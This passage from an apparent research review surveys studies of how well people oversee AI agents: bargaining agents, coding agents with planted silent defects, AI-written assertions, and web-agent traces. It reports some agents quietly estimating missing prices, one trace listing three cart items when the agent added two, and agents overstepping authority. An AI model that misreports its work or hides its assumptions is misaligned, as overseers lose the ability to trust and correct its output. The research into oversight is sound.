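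It is hard to tell from this sample whether other people would be more or less likely to notice a weak agent. Anthropic's employees know more about language models than most people and might be quicker to suspect a weak one. But they were volunteers with a friendly interest in the product, spending the company's money and trading with colleagues. Most probably had little reason to scrutinise a $12 sale. Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot with self-selected participants, and says the lack of human involvement doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

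### Why one person's own deals reveal so little

A user who can't see other people's results would have trouble judging an agent by its record, because prices vary for many reasons besides the agent's quality and each person makes few deals. In market A, participants averaged about 5.4 deals each, counting each of the 186 deals once for the buyer and once for the seller.

Suppose a user wants to compare two agents, one of which gets her $2.50 more per deal on average. Suppose also that her results vary for other reasons, such as the condition of the goods and how badly the other side wants them, with a standard deviation of $10. This figure is an assumption. The number of deals she needs with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% threshold, is

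*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2.50² ≈ 250

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. At 5.4 deals a week, she would have to use each agent for about 46 weeks, nearly two years in all, and both agents would have to stay the same throughout.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed variation:

| Variation in price for other reasons | Deals needed with each agent | Chance that the better agent has the better average after 5.4 deals each |
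|---|---|---|
| $5 | About 60 | 79% |
| $10 | About 250 | 66% |
| $20 | About 1,000 | 58% |

Anthropic's results give a rough check on the $10. For the 44 items that both models sold, the average gap and its *p*-value imply that the gap had a standard deviation of about $9, or a little over $6 for a single sale. These figures are for identical items with known owners. A user who sells a bike with one agent and a lamp with another faces more variation, so $10 seems a reasonable guess.

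The last column also affects how to interpret the 17 to 11 split. With a standard deviation of $10, someone who correctly compared the prices in her two markets would find that Opus had done better only about 66% of the time. Among 28 such people, we would expect 18 or 19 to favour Opus, and in the experiment 17 did. This calculation leaves out the two extra deals, which should have made Opus look even better to anyone who valued them, and everything else people care about besides price. Even so, the split is about as consistent with people reading the prices carefully as with people ignoring them.

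Anthropic could see the difference because it had 782 deals from all four markets and could compare sales of the same item under different agents. A user could make a more limited comparison by looking up what similar bikes sell for, which would show that $38 was low if the usual price was $65. Checking prices would help less if the gap was $2.50, and hardly at all with unusual goods such as a hand-painted jack-o'-lantern on cardboard.

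### Whether stronger agents win elsewhere

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human participants. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026), a blog commentary, comes closest to a critique. It accepts that the losers didn't notice, but points out that Anthropic sells the stronger model and benefits from a finding that it earns its users money. It also contrasts the result with Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which agents chose among merchants on behalf of consumers. When the number of merchants rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by only 4.3% with the older GPT-4o. This suggests that a newer model's advantage in one kind of market may not carry over to another. The steeper fall doesn't necessarily mean a worse final result, however, since the models may have started from different levels.

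Liang and Xu (2026) tested this more systematically in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using 9,840 negotiations between AI agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated the quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. Among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to get better terms. With GPT-5.2 as the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the gains from trade, while the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%.

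The pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the smallest share of any top model in that role. A user who knew that her agent was highly capable would therefore still not know whether it bargained well. Liang and Xu also found that the split of the gains depended more on a number in the instructions stating how patient the agent should be than on anything else they varied. This seems to conflict with the failure of aggressive instructions in the staff market, although "be aggressive" is much vaguer than a stated discount rate. Anthropic notes that its result is also in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

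In the same study, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models. Loss-making contracts are easy to catch this way because a program can calculate whether either side loses money. The check would still approve a contract that left the buyer with 35% of the gains when she could have had 38%.

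Owners who check only whether their agent closed the deal would find it just as hard to tell a good bargainer from a bad one. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and measured how much of the available bargaining range each kept when buying from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 lowest, at 0.596. Accepting the first offer would have scored 0.50. Yet every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the negotiations it finished with honest suppliers.

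People can sometimes tell better agents from worse ones when shown well-chosen examples. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), demonstrations that highlighted differences in agents' behaviour helped participants choose better agents and decide when to delegate to them. But the researchers had deliberately made poor moves fairly easy to spot, and a weak opening price in a negotiation is usually harder to notice.

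### Whether people undervalue the assistance that earns most

Participants in the staff market couldn't choose how much to delegate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave 243 people that choice and compared what they preferred with what they earned. People played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. No player knew the others' values. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Each group played three games of nine turns, each with a different kind of AI help, all based on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

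- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't veto it.

Participants could choose on every turn whether to use the AI. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the maximum possible. They compared these results with those of groups from an earlier study, who had played without AI and averaged 0.537.

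| Kind of help | Group's gain over playing without AI | *p*, corrected for testing three kinds | Would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 1.00 | 44.0% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 1.00 | 15.2% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.10 | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% wanted no AI help. More than twice as many people chose the advisor as the delegate, even though the delegate had better results. Zhu and colleagues call this a mismatch between preference and performance.

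This is weak evidence that people here also failed to see which agent served them best. The delegate's advantage isn't statistically significant after the correction, and the comparison group played in a different study at a different time. The gain for individual players was also small, at 0.028 on a baseline of 0.179 (corrected *p* = 0.20), or about 65 cents a game, judging by the average bonus of $4.50.

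Each participant also played only one game with each kind of help. Group scores had a standard deviation of about 0.21, far more than the average gap of 0.078 between advisor and delegate games. If the scores in the two games were independent, only about 60% of groups would have earned more in the delegate game. Many of those who preferred the advisor may have done so because they earned more with it.

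Their reasons don't settle the matter either. The researchers asked which kind of help they would prefer if they played again, and some valued control for its own sake. One participant liked the advisor because "I still have full control". Someone who knowingly gives up 65 cents to make her own decisions hasn't misjudged anything. But the most common reason people gave for choosing the advisor was that it was effective, and on average it barely improved their group's results. This is the best sign in the study that some of them overrated it, though the researchers used another AI model to help sort the reasons and didn't compare those reasons with each person's earnings.

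Using the delegate may not have been a player's best choice. In the games where a delegate was available, players who never let it make a proposal averaged 0.218, while those who did averaged 0.201. Players chose whether to use the delegate, so better bargainers may have been less likely to use it. Another possible explanation is that the delegate's proposals created gains that the other players shared, so a player could do well by declining the delegate while others used theirs.

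There is somewhat better evidence that people undervalued particular suggestions. In accepted trades, proposals made with the advisor's help produced average joint gains of 3.20, against 2.68 for those that players wrote alone. When players asked the advisor for a proposal, they submitted it unchanged 70.6% of the time. When they changed it, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, they stuck to their original decision to accept or decline an offer 96% of the time, even when it recommended the opposite. Haste may explain some of this, since the AI took about ten seconds to respond and players had only a minute for each proposal. Players may also have had good reasons for their choices, because a trade that increases the joint gains can still leave one side with little.

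After each game, Zhu and colleagues also asked players whether the AI had helped them perform better. The answers are much more direct evidence of what players noticed than their preferences for the next game. Comparing each player's answer with her earnings would better test whether people can tell which kind of help earned them more.

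## Experiments with faults planted in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, studies people supervising a coding agent whose code contains planted faults. Researchers who plant a fault know that it is there and what would expose it, whereas in the staff market nobody could say which deals a participant should have recognised as bad.

Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks. In each task, the agent wrote one function, a self-contained piece of a program, and put it straight into the participant's file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or reopen the task description. They could hand in the work only after it passed automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

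The researchers controlled the code the agent first delivered for each task. Of each participant's six tasks, two came with correct code, two with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and two with a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks, with one of each kind per round, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

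The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident participants were in the final code and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, both rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is observable checking, such as running a test or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is finding the planted fault and fixing it, which participants did for 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%).

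### The refund that the code ignored

In the billing task, the function had to work out each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. A refund should reduce the total, and a cancelled charge shouldn't count at all. The faulty function treated refunds as cancellations and so ignored them. Some made-up amounts show which tests would reveal this:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty function |
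|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, since the task description mentions cancellations, but the faulty function passes that test. A participant could find the fault only by running the refund test or reading the code.

Nine of the 12 people who met this fault fixed it. The other five tasks went worse:

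| Task | Planted fault | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class timetable | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Leaves out members who have already attended another class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
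| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The timetable fault was one extra character, a "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". A participant could expose it only by testing two classes in the same room, with one starting exactly when the other ended. Eleven of the 12 handed in the faulty code, and average confidence on that task was still above 4 out of 5.

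### Where the checking broke down

People rarely accepted the code without any check of their own. The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Agent delivered a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
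| Participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 28 |

The last figure includes two faults that participants fixed without going through the intermediate stages. Adding those two to the 30 gives a detection rate of 32 in 71 (45%), slightly higher than the share of faults fixed.

In 23 of the 43 failures, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code. In another six, they did only the required check. In five, they tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the fault, and in five more, their tests exposed the fault but they didn't see what the output meant. In the remaining four, they recognised the fault but failed to repair it.

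People therefore missed faults most often because they ran a check that could not have revealed them. Few failures came from neglecting to check, or from looking at the evidence and missing it. Effort may still have influenced which check people chose, since thinking up a refund test is harder than rerunning an example. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more important ones would have prompted more checking.

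Some participants also delegated the checking, for instance by running tests the agent had written. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program in stages, suggests that this offers little protection. The results of an agent's own tests barely predicted whether its code would pass the benchmark's hidden tests. After a stage failed, the agents missed the error 94.9% of the time.

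People's expectations can also lead them to look for the wrong kind of fault. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) is an eye-tracking study of programmers reviewing code labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and more problems of quality or consistency. A reviewer with that expectation might approve a refund rule that is neatly written but logically wrong.

#### Confidence, thoroughness and time

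Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they hadn't. If an employer had asked participants to flag work they were unsure about, they would have flagged little of the faulty code.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right (*p* = 0.014). But people who generally gave high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than people who gave low ones.

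Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how much longer participants looked when they recognised the fault. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, which nearly everyone got wrong, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task.

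Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed the fault (62%) than when they missed it (43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither set of measurements reliably predicted whether they would find the fault.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. Occasionally the suggestion was deliberately wrong, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. The researchers had not warned the students. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with a single press of the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts every suggestion also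 accepts the wrong ones. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted fewer wrong ones, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.26).

### After feedback, and after a visible failure

Between the first and second rounds of the agent experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Participants made some extra check about equally often in both rounds, in about 92% of cases in the first and 91% in the second. Their checks were more often relevant to the task in the second round, though that change could be chance. They also interpreted the results better, recognising the fault in 19 of the 20 cases where they had evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

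Feedback is the obvious explanation, but everyone received it, so the researchers can't separate its effect from that of practice. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, did conclude that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Users at work, however, seldom learn within minutes which of the last three pieces of work they accepted were faulty. Participants' confidence on the silent-defect tasks also barely changed after the feedback, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

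The published results don't include how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate or *d′*, a measure of sensitivity that combines that rate with the detection rate. Participants may have become more suspicious of everything, but suspicion alone wouldn't have counted as a success, because they had to find and repair the particular fault.

A visible failure might also make people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user recalled that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". The researchers looked at whether such an effect lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If a drop this large is real, it would suggest that the failure made participants briefly more attentive rather than changing their considered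 opinion of the agent.

The second group had only six people, which is too few to establish such a drop, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The 9% rate is also oddly low. Participants whose silent defect came before the visible failure in the round fixed it in 14 of 36 cases, or 39%. If the extra attention had worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level.

The published counts also disagree by one case. The overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure is 40% of 35, or 14, but the separate counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. One case matters with so few people. If participants had fixed 2 of the 11, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a *p*-value of about 0.14 instead of the published 0.023. However, the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how hard each task was (*p* = 0.020).

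When a failure is visible, people do at least know there is something to repair. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted small bugs in AI-written code for 917 students on an introductory programming course. They warned the students that the AI was likely to make mistakes and let them see which test had failed. Students often repaired these bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than when the failure came from their own prompt. Beginners can evidently repair a good deal of faulty code when a test has already detected the fault.

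### Judging a statement about the code

Reading all the code an agent produces takes a long time, so some researchers have proposed that people review short statements of what the code must do. One such statement is an assertion, a line in a program that tests a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. If a programmer can tell whether the assertions are right, the computer can use them to check the rest of the code.

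In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers judge AI-written assertions about small Python functions. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged a balanced mix of correct and incorrect assertions. They could assume that the functions themselves were correct.

One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, in order and without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that still contained both 1s, so it raised an error even though the result was correct. Only 10% of the people who judged this assertion saw that it was wrong, while 92% of those who judged a correct assertion about the same function saw that it was right.

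Over all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct and 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their detection rate was therefore 49.0%, and their false-alarm rate was 100% − 73.9% = 26.1%, which gives

*d′* = z(0.490) − z(0.261) ≈ −0.03 − (−0.64) ≈ 0.6

The imaginary reviewer at the start had a *d′* of 1.03.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards accepting what an AI has written. That could explain why the two accuracy rates differ, but removing the bias wouldn't help much. With the same *d′* and no bias, participants would have been right about 62% of both kinds of assertion, compared with their actual average of 61% over the two kinds. They would have caught more of the incorrect assertions but also wrongly rejected almost as many more of the correct ones.

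The overall figure also hides large differences between functions. Kaufman and colleagues published separate rates for five of the 26, chosen because the gap in accuracy between the correct and incorrect assertion was especially large or small:

| Function | Flagged the incorrect assertion | Flagged the correct assertion | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |
| match_parens | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |
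| has_close_elements | 18% | 23% | −0.2 |
| choose_num | 60% | 39% | 0.5 |
| any_int | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |

For `match_parens`, people flagged the incorrect assertion 82% of the time, but they flagged the correct one just as often. For `common`, they accepted both assertions nearly every time. In both cases they could hardly tell the two assertions apart. Each percentage comes from only about 14 answers on average, so the exact values of *d′* mean little, but they show that people judged some assertions well and others no better than chance.

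Participants' confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. They took longer to reject an incorrect assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept one (97 seconds). They had nothing to repair in this task, so they spent the extra time judging the assertion.

#### Explanations did not help

Most of the assertions had a comment explaining them in plain English. Before collecting the data, Kaufman and colleagues predicted that the comments would help, but participants were no more accurate with them than without, even when the comment described the assertion exactly.

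Incomplete comments seem to have done some harm. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment (*p* = 0.037) and more confident than people who had seen no comment (4.25 against 3.99). This matters for agents because they usually deliver their work with a fluent summary. Other research on explanations often leaves out cases where the AI is wrong. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), for example, measured how explanations affected the trust of 34 participants but wasn't designed to test whether they could spot wrong recommendations.

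Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning as they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, they gave an example on which it would fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. This approach works poorly when a wrong assertion looks plausible, because nothing prompts the programmer to look for a counterexample. Similarly, a participant who waited for the billing code to look suspicious might never have tried a refund.

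### How much skill helps

In the agent experiment, participants who rated themselves as better Python programmers fixed more silent defects. With two silent defects per person, the six beginners fixed 2 of 12 (16.7%), the intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14 (57.1%). The trend is narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.041).

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to whether people noticed the planted faults. People who often delegate work to agents get practice in writing instructions and accepting results, but they seldom learn which accepted results were wrong. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so they did not sense that they needed help.

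Kaufman and colleagues found that neither programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions nor use of language models predicted how well participants judged the assertions. This may be because participants had to judge the assertions by reading them, whereas people who supervised the agent could run code, and a good programmer knows which cases are worth trying. Most participants in the assertion study also had at least moderate Python skills, which makes an effect of skill harder to detect.

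*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked business professionals who couldn't program to judge an AI's data analyses from plain-language descriptions. Although the researchers encouraged them to distrust the AI and paid them to find flaws, the participants couldn't reliably verify the analyses. Clearer descriptions of the steps helped somewhat. Suspicion and a reward don't seem to make up for missing knowledge, as the theory of credence goods predicts.

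Judging by these results, knowing the subject probably improves detection when it lets the user devise a better test. But the advanced programmers still missed 6 of their 14 silent defects in functions short enough to read in full.

### The effort of checking

If checking is tiring, users may do less of it as the day goes on. Guangrui Fan and three colleagues studied this in an experiment for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, 60 participants worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to using AI through suggestions in the code, a chat window or a structured form for writing prompts. All the AI conditions used the same model, so differences between them came from the interface.

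AI help reduced the immediate workload, sped up the work and made the results more accurate. But stress and fatigue increased during the tasks, and the researchers linked part of this increase to what they call verification load. They calculated it from the number of failures, the time until the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities.

The link is a correlation, because the researchers could assign people to an interface but not to a level of verification load. The index also does not separate careful checking from difficulty. A programmer who pauses may be struggling, or may be checking the code as successful participants did in *Looks Fine to Me*, where time without typing was associated with finding the fault. Fatigue is not a measure of missed faults either. Tired people plausibly miss more, but testing this would require planting faults early and late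 in a session.

The illustrative model of a user who weighs the effort of checking shows how large such an effect could be. With an agent that is right 60% of the time, she checks for 11.6 minutes, and 12.5% of her tasks end in an undetected failure. If fatigue made each minute of checking twice as burdensome, she would stop after 4.7 minutes, and undetected failures would rise to 25% of tasks.

People may not notice the effort, however. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 developers had to understand pieces of code with and without an AI assistant. The assistant increased their measured workload but not the workload they reported. The researchers attribute the increase to developers having to manage the assistant while still having to understand the code. Developers who knew Java better read code more efficiently on their own, but the assistant increased their workload too.

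Self-reports in other studies are mixed. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), developers reported a lower workload when they used GitHub Copilot in controlled tasks. In their everyday work, however, they reported a higher mental load on tasks where they used AI than on those where they didn't, possibly because they turned to AI for the harder tasks. How the work is presented can also make it easier to evaluate. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), participants reported less mental load when the assistant presented tests along with its code suggestions, because they had something concrete to reason about.

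### From short tasks to real repositories

The 39% from the agent experiment depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how many silent defects programmers catch at work. The figure would have been 22% with only the three hardest tasks and 57% with only the three easiest. A different set of six tasks could have given almost any figure in that range, or one outside it.

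Faults were also far more common in these experiments than users of a good agent should expect. Half of the code that initially passed the automatic checks was faulty, and about half of the assertions were incorrect. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so detection rates at work could be lower. False alarms would also make up a larger share of the results people flagged. If programmers with the detection and false-alarm rates from the assertion study reviewed 100 results, 10 of them faulty, they would catch about five faults and wrongly flag 23 good results.

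The size of real projects makes them harder to review. A repository, a software project's collection of files, may contain thousands of functions that affect one another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 55% of surveyed developers said that large or multi-file changes by agents were difficult to review. But the experiments also leave out much that helps reviewers. Professionals have colleagues, existing tests and knowledge of the project, and may face real consequences for mistakes. Customers will also probably report some faults later, such as a refund that doesn't appear on a bill.

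Planted faults may also differ from agents' real mistakes, a concern raised in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which uses planted faults to test automated checkers. The results of *FeatureArc* give some idea of what the real mistakes are like. Of 1,304 stages in which an agent's work failed the hidden tests, 236 failed because the tests would not compile with the new code, and most of those were the agent's fault. A missing function or a wrong type of input usually causes a visible error as soon as another part of the program needs it. But passing the agents' own tests predicted the outcome so poorly that some of the remaining failures must have looked like finished work. Agents therefore do produce silent defects on their own, though the share of real failures that are silent is unknown.

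The comparisons within each experiment should carry over to real work better than the rates. Confidence was a poor guide in these experiments, and it would be a good one at work only if something about real projects made people better at sensing their own mistakes. Quick feedback might do that, but one round of it had almost no effect on confidence in the agent experiment. People also have to choose a test that can reveal the fault in a project of any size, and a larger project only gives them more tests to choose from.

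Records from real repositories can't replace planted faults, because nobody knows how many faults those repositories contain. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes made by agents were not associated with a higher risk of defects than changes made by people. But the researchers identified defects by tracing later repairs back to the changes that caused them, so they couldn't count faults that nobody had found. The comparison is fair only if developers are equally likely to discover faults in agents' code and in people's code.

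*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs in its benchmark, a collection of known bugs from real projects. That figure follows from how the researchers assembled the collection, so it doesn't measure how often people notice bugs. The benchmark does allow a comparison between bugs that people caught before accepting a change and bugs that came to light only afterwards. Claude Opus 5, working as a reviewer and limited to its five main findings, identified 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, so the bugs that people missed were also harder for the model.

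## Experiments in checking the record of what a web agent did

People often use computer-use agents for web research. These agents operate a browser or other software by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. The user usually gets only an answer and a trace, the record of the steps behind it. This makes the work harder to check than an agent's code, which a programmer can run on another example.

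Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, has a fairly typical trace. The user first sees a step-by-step plan, which she can edit. While the agent works, she can watch its browser and take over, and she has to approve any action that can't be undone. Each action appears as a line of text linked to a screenshot, with a summary after each group of actions. At the end she gets an answer and a short account of the process.

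*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with this trace and with alternatives to it. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

### The aquarium passes

The researchers first watched people use the existing system. Each participant gave the agent three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. Participants could edit the plan, step in or try again, so the results reflect the combined work of the person and the agent.

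One of the nine completed attempts at the pizza task was wrong, as were five of the ten at the recipe task and ten of the twelve at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three ended up with the correct answer.

The task shows how an assumption can disappear into a result. If the two-year-old gets in free, the family saves

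4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − (2 × adult pass + child pass)

Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a child's ticket $30, an adult pass $100 and a child's pass $70. These prices are made up. The answer then depends on what the agent assumes:

| Assumption | Saving |
|---|---|
| Standard prices, all found on the website | $170 |
| Child's ticket estimated at $20 | $130 |
| The family are local residents and get $5 off each ticket | $110 |
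| The family go at weekends, when each ticket costs $5 more | $230 |

A user who checks the sums will find no mistake in any row. To catch the estimate, she has to ask where the $20 came from. The estimate is the only clear error, since the last two rows could be right for some families.

The real aquarium also charged different prices on different days and offered a discount to residents of Washington State. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived elsewhere. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the page. The aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, whereas the Seattle Children's Museum website lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington.

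A more capable agent might have found the child's price, but it would still have had to ask where the family lived. The problem also arises when AI makes charts. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Fernandes et al., 2026) cites research in which models made consequential choices that users had left open, and the users didn't notice.

Reading the trace didn't always help. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. Nine of the twelve participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long or repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it without checking.

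### Users who change their minds about what is correct

It was sometimes unclear whether a result was wrong. The three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Another participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". Several participants changed the task after seeing a result, for example by adding dishes to the order once they had seen the menu.

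Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring when a user changed the task, and they counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the user had specified something else. A stricter standard would have marked more results wrong. It would also have counted the person with five recipes as accepting faulty work, even though that person had noticed the fault and didn't mind it.

Some users also care about how the agent reached a result. Mittal and colleagues cite research on "delegation regret", which found that people often regretted delegating when an agent had overstepped its authority, even if they rated the final result a success. A detection rate based only on the final answer leaves out this kind of failure.

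Such disagreements make it hard to calculate a detection rate from ordinary use, so the researchers' other two studies used questions with known answers and asked participants to judge finished results. These studies measure whether people can recognise when an answer is wrong by a fixed standard, but not whether they would apply that standard to their own tasks.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

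A trace has to be detailed enough to reveal an error, but people may not read it if it is too detailed. The researchers tried three summaries:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A text with citations described the result and linked phrases to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, each with a tick if the agent had met it, and the assumptions the agent had made. For museum passes, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

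Twelve people, eight of them from the previous study, used all three displays and could always consult the full trace. With each display, they judged two wrong results and one right one from an agent running on GPT-4o. They could call a result correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell.

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time on wrong results |
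|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. People did best with the list of requirements and assumptions, but this doesn't show that the list caused the improvement. Each display came with its own three questions, so the errors in one set may have been easier to find. In the experiment with planted code faults, the share of faults that participants fixed varied far more between tasks than accuracy does between these displays. Even if the sets of questions were equally hard and all the answers were independent, a difference as large as 9 against 15 out of 23 would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

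The scoring also differed slightly between displays. On some questions, the researchers accepted "too little information" as a correct judgement, so a participant could get credit for doubting a result without finding the fault. They did this for both of the wrong results shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

People also spent longest with the list. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, and some complained that the list was disconnected from the process. The extra work may partly explain why they caught more errors. Across all the results, participants took an average of 8.7 minutes to check an answer with the list, although they had estimated that they could do these tasks themselves in about 7 minutes. The comparison is rough because the checking times include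 thinking aloud and the longest estimate participants could choose was "10+" minutes. But a user who needed longer to check an answer than to do the task would have little reason to delegate it and then check.

#### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong result, their most common reason was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical". Others were reassured by evidence in the display, such as screenshots of the kind of page they would have consulted themselves.

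A sensible process is weak evidence that a result is right, because wrong results usually have one too. In the aquarium task, an agent that finds every price and an agent that invents one both open the aquarium's site, look up tickets and passes, multiply by four and subtract. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all results are wrong, and that 95% of right results and 80% of wrong ones come with a process that looks sensible. Seeing such a process then raises the chance that the result is right from 50% to only 54%. The conclusion holds whenever the agent plans better than it carries out its plans.

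Looking at the process does help when a step is missing. One task was to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the agent's answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart can show an omission like this, but if the agent had checked the reviews and misread them, the flowchart would have looked fine.

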